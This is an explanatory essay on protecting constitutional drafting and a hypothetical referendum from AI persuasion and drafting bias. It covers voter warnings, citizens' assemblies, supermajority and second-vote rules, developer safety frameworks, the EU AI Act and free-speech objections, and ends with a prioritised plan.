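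Suppose the Yes chatbot in the invented referendum talks to a million No voters on the eve of the vote and would normally persuade one in ten to switch. A warning that halves the effect would cut the number of switches from 100,000, enough for a tie, to 50,000. The warning costs almost nothing to display, but training takes more effort. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people became less susceptible to AI persuasion after an exercise of about 15 minutes in which they played the part of a model in training. Giving it to all 5 million voters would take about 1.25 million hours.

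Warnings may weaken honest arguments as much as misleading ones, because neither warning experiment on politics tested whether people became better at telling them apart. Warnings also depend on the campaign's cooperation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants thought worse of the campaign's methods after seeing its instructions and wanted stronger penalties for it, so a campaign has a reason to hide its instructions or publish a harmless version. People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day.

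### The hourglass and the citizens' assembly

The political theorist Jon Elster recommended an hourglass-shaped process for writing constitutions, in which the whole public can take part at the beginning and end, and a small body drafts in private in between. Privacy lets drafters change their minds and trade concessions without losing face. James Madison reportedly said that the Philadelphia convention of 1787 would never have agreed on a constitution if it had debated in public.

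The narrow middle stage, when delegates draft in private, offers some protection against an AI swarm. Thousands of invented citizens can't pressure delegates in real time if nobody outside knows which delegates are wavering. But an AI drafter's slant also enters at this stage, and the same privacy hides it. A sensible compromise is to keep the drafters' discussions private but publish the AI records with the finished text.

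A final referendum works as a check only if voters can realistically reject the draft. Chile's voters rejected one draft by 62% to 38% in 2022 and a second, from a body with very different politics, by 56% to 44% in 2023. Public input during drafting is easier to ignore. Iceland's drafters published successive versions online in 2011 and took comments. Two thirds of voters backed the text in an advisory referendum the next year, but parliament never adopted it.

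Randomly chosen citizens' assemblies protect the first stage from fake participants, because the organisers pick the members and can check that each one exists. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) describes how Taiwan's digital ministry recruited 447 citizens through a text-message lottery in 2024 to discuss online scams. Support for forcing platforms to disclose how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the trade-offs. Nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content, and anti-fraud legislation followed within months.

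Taiwan's result shows that deliberation changes minds, but not that the later opinions were better. Whoever writes the briefing papers can steer the discussion, and members may ask a slanted chatbot about the topic at home. A random sample of 447 has a margin of error of almost 5 points even if everyone invited takes part, and in practice some decline.

A government can also change an assembly's proposals before they reach the ballot. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly helped bring about the 2018 referendum in which 66% voted to lift the constitutional ban on abortion. Another assembly proposed changes to the constitution's articles on the family and care, but the government put its own wording to voters in 2024, and they rejected both amendments by more than two to one. The wording was not the only complaint, but the case is a reason to let an assembly publicly accept or reject the final text.

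### Rules for the draft and the ballot

**Published instructions and versions.** If the drafters must publish every instruction, model version and intermediate draft, outsiders can rerun the process and look for clauses that someone chose. Storage is cheap, and the main expense is removing personal details. Kingsland is a precedent, since nobody could have traced its data-centre ordinance without the city manager's 1,974 ChatGPT sessions. The safeguard fails if an official uses a private account, so an independent body should collect the records during the drafting.

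**Rival drafts.** Putting a second draft on the ballot weakens the drafters' power to set the agenda. Switzerland already does this without AI. Its parliament can put a counter-proposal beside a citizens' initiative, voters may approve both, and a further question decides which one wins if both pass. AI drafting helps an opposition with few lawyers, but it could also produce dozens of rival drafts. With three or more on the ballot, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (a Condorcet cycle), which can return power to whoever sets the order of the votes. One official rival, backed by opposition parties or a citizens' assembly, avoids most of this problem.

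**Clause-by-clause votes.** Separate questions prevent bundles like Turkey's. In 2024, Irish voters voted separately on the family and care amendments. Voting on all 150 articles of a constitution this way would exhaust people, though, and they might approve a stronger president but reject the stronger court meant to restrain him. It makes more sense to hold separate votes on only the few most disputed clauses.

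A delay of several months before the vote gives examiners time to audit the draft and opponents time to organise. Qatar's voters had no such delay in 2024. A delay does not prevent a chatbot campaign in the final week, when persuasion counts most. It also gives fake accounts and slanted assistants longer to work, so it helps little unless someone uses the time to check the draft and the campaign around it.

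A **supermajority** rule sets the threshold for passing a draft above half the vote. This makes it harder to push a draft through but easier to block a popular one. The table shows how many of 5 million voters a manipulator would have to switch in each case.

| Share of the vote needed | To pass a draft that has 48% support | To block a draft that has 61% support |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 100,001 | 550,000 |
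| At least 55% | 350,000 | 300,001 |
| At least 60% | 600,000 | 50,001 |

Florida requires 60% of the vote to amend its constitution, so an abortion rights amendment failed in 2024 with 57%. A high threshold therefore protects the public only from manipulators who want change. If the existing constitution is unfair, the threshold also makes it harder to fix.

One safeguard is to require a second vote. Nevada's voters must approve a citizens' constitutional amendment at two general elections in a row. In 2022 about 53% backed open primaries and ranked-choice voting, and in 2024 about 53% voted against them, so the amendment failed. Different people turned out and the campaigns had changed, so the reversal isn't clean evidence that the first result was a passing mood.

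A second vote is the best defence against a late surge of AI persuasion. Suppose a chatbot wins the invented referendum for the draft by getting 100,001 voters to switch at the last minute. If the effect fades as it did in the follow-up to the experiments with debaters, only about 15,000 of those voters would still support the draft five to ten months later, and its share would fall to 48.3%. The campaign could run the chatbot again, but it would have to pay for it again and opponents would be ready. A second vote does not help against a slow drift in opinion, which may have gone further by then. A safeguard against drift is to ask voters at fixed intervals whether to call a constitutional convention, as some American states do. New York asks every 20 years.

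### What developers can do

Developers can test whether their models are able to manipulate people. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company looks for and how it responds to them. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues provide evidence about whether a model has this ability. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework, and said it would address it through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

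These tests could catch an unusually manipulative model. They are badly suited to detecting a small lean that is harmless in any one conversation and matters only because millions of people use the same assistant. Each company also sets its own threshold, and anyone can retrain an open model after its release.

Some AI companies publish rules for their models' everyday behaviour. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec let models write general political arguments, but not persuasion tailored to exploit the traits of a particular person or group. Under Anthropic's Constitution, Claude should by default be even-handed on political questions, and should not influence people in ways it would be uncomfortable disclosing. Both companies present these rules as respecting people's ability to reason for themselves.

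These rules restricted tailoring but allowed instructions to supply facts, which is an odd choice because such instructions increased persuasion much more than personal data did in the British experiments. Rules about balance also don't stop a campaign from openly asking for one side's case. The rules are more useful to a voter who asks an ordinary assistant for advice, and to an examiner, who can test whether the model follows its developer's published rules.

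The companies write these rules and can change them. Stanger offers Facebook's Oversight Board as a warning. Facebook set it up in 2020 to review content decisions and gave it more than $200 million, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

Several scholars would let the public make the choice. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 representative, randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would pick three AI constitutions from those proposed by companies, research organisations and petitions with 100,000 electronic signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) would instead have the public draft the document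 through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and would require every frontier model in the country to be trained on it.

Letting the public choose these rules would give them a legitimacy they now lack, but the choice would have every weakness of the process the rules are meant to protect. Fake signatures could get a constitution onto the council's list, an AI summary could drop minority views, and the government body that compiles the training material could slant the discussion. If most companies adopted the same constitution, any bias in it would reach all their users at once.

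Stanger would rather spread control among public libraries and other local institutions, which would run small AI systems under their own rules. Users could take their stored history to another provider. A founding federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. A public that used many independently run systems would be less exposed to one company's decisions, unless the systems all ran on the same few models.

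### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union has the most developed law on the subject. Its AI Act has banned manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). All the conditions that the German regulator lists in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* must be met:

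1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulative AI requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. It does not require proof that a human meant to deceive. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the European Commission's guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason as long as it explains the system's objectives and how it works.

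A campaign chatbot that hides its goal falls outside that exemption, but this doesn't make it illegal. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the guidelines describe significant harm as physical, psychological, financial or economic. A voter who approves a constitution without learning that it lengthens the president's term has suffered a serious loss that doesn't fit easily into any of those categories. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticises the guidelines for lacking concrete examples about elections.

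The EU AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, and generated content must carry a mark that software can read. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to add the mark. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. AI labels of this kind had no effect on persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The two researchers suggest borrowing from the EU's law on political advertising, which makes advertisers name the sponsor and explain how they use personal data for targeting, but does not cover chatbots.

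Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. Pearl Cohen's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes an exception for text that people have reviewed and for which a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* explains that superficial checks would not count under the draft guidelines. But a ministry whose lawyers had properly reviewed an AI-written constitution could probably publish it without mentioning the AI.

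The Act will apply stricter rules to AI systems it classes as high-risk, which providers may sell only after assessing the risks. These include AI intended to influence a referendum. The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include a chatbot that politicians use to win support for a policy, and an app that matches voters with parties. A tool that writes slogans for party staff to review is not high-risk, and neither is a neutral chatbot that explains when and where to vote.

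The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027. If Hungary holds its referendum before then, a persuasive chatbot in that campaign will not have to meet them.

The larger gap is subtle steering, because none of the Commission's examples of high-risk AI would cover an editing tool that unintentionally nudges millions of posts in the same direction. An AI that drafts a judgment in a small-claims case counts as high-risk, but the examples don't include an AI that drafts a constitution or one that sorts the public's submissions. Classification under the Act also depends on what a system is for. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft guidelines leave out general-purpose chatbots with sufficient safeguards and general recommendation systems, even though recommendation systems can influence political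 opinions in practice. It calls on the Commission to clarify which safeguards are sufficient. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

### The case against regulating a model's values

Governments could close the gap by regulating the values that companies train into their models. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that much of this regulation would violate the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. An AI developer's constitution has human authors, appears under the company's name and takes positions on disputed questions. McMullan and Frazier point out that OpenAI's Model Spec allows some white lies while Anthropic's Constitution forbids nearly all of them, which makes each document an expression of its company's values. American courts rarely let a government dictate such content. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that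 required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised.

The main counterargument is that these documents work like machine instructions written in English, and governments regulate machines. McMullan and Frazier accept this for practical provisions, such as caution over medical advice, but not for choices about honesty or politics. In their view, a government could still make companies publish their rules, ban help with crimes, regulate conduct and refuse to buy models whose values it dislikes. That last power deserves suspicion in a constitutional process because a government could choose a drafting model that favours its views, and the free-speech guarantee would not stop it.

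Their reasoning applies only to American governments. European law lets legislators place proportionate restrictions on expression for good reasons. But the practical danger is the same everywhere, because a government that can rewrite a model's values can pass that power to a successor who wants the opposite values. McMullan and Frazier also warn that a single approved set of values could be worse than any one objectionable model.

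A ban on manipulation could be abused in the same way. Suppose the government in the invented referendum appoints the regulator, and three weeks before the vote the regulator shuts down the No campaign's chatbot for "manipulative" appeals to fear. A court might clear the chatbot two months later, after the vote. Even a regulator acting in good faith might do this, since trained raters often disagree about borderline messages.

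Rules about facts that anyone can check are harder to abuse. For example, it is possible to establish clearly whether a chatbot displayed its sponsor, kept its logs and ran on the instructions its campaign published, but not whether it was fair. The body that enforces the rules should have members whom both campaigns accept and should treat government and opposition identically. Its decisions should be open to appeal in a court that can rule within days.

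### A plan for the invented referendum

The consultation has closed, but parliament can still change the ballot and the date. The steps below put cheap and urgent measures before expensive ones, and errors that affect every voter before those that affect only some.

1. **Save the records this week.** An independent body, such as the national audit office, should copy all 40,000 submissions, the AI's sorting, the instructions, the model versions and every draft, and publish them without personal details. This comes first because it is cheap and because no later check can replace a deleted file.
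2. **Audit the sorting and the draft before the campaign starts.** Reading a random sample of submissions and generating test drafts would take days, not months. A campaign chatbot reaches only the voters who talk to it, whereas a faulty draft limits everybody's choice. The auditors should also contact a sample of the people named on submissions, in case some are fake.
3. **Put the term limit on the ballot as a separate question.** The 15% who asked for it don't prove that a majority wants it, but they are enough to justify asking. If the opposition parties can agree on a complete rival draft, it should go on the ballot too.
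4. **Hold the vote at least six months after publishing the corrected text.** Opponents need time to read it and organise. Because the draft is losing, No campaigners will suspect that a delay is meant to help Yes, so both campaigns should agree on the date and neither should be able to move it afterwards.
5. **Require disclosure from campaign chatbots, and test the ordinary ones.** Each campaign chatbot should display its sponsor, its side and its instructions before the conversation starts, and keep its logs. On the evidence so far, this might halve its effect. The electoral commission should also test the popular assistants every week and publish the results. This step ranks below the ballot changes because chatbots that have to recruit their own audience probably can't close a gap of 200,000 votes.
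6. **Agree now on a second vote if the result is close.** If the draft passes with less than 55%, voters would decide again six months later, and the draft would take effect only if it passed both times. This is the strongest protection against a last-minute surge, but it costs a second national vote and makes change harder, so it belongs at the end of the list. Both campaigns have to accept the rule before anyone knows the result, or the losing side will see it as a trick.

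The plan leaves out a 60% threshold, because requiring more votes for a draft that is already behind would ensure that the existing constitution wins. It also leaves out new rules for AI developers. Such rules could matter a great deal for the next constitution, but parliament couldn't write, test and enforce them fairly before this vote.
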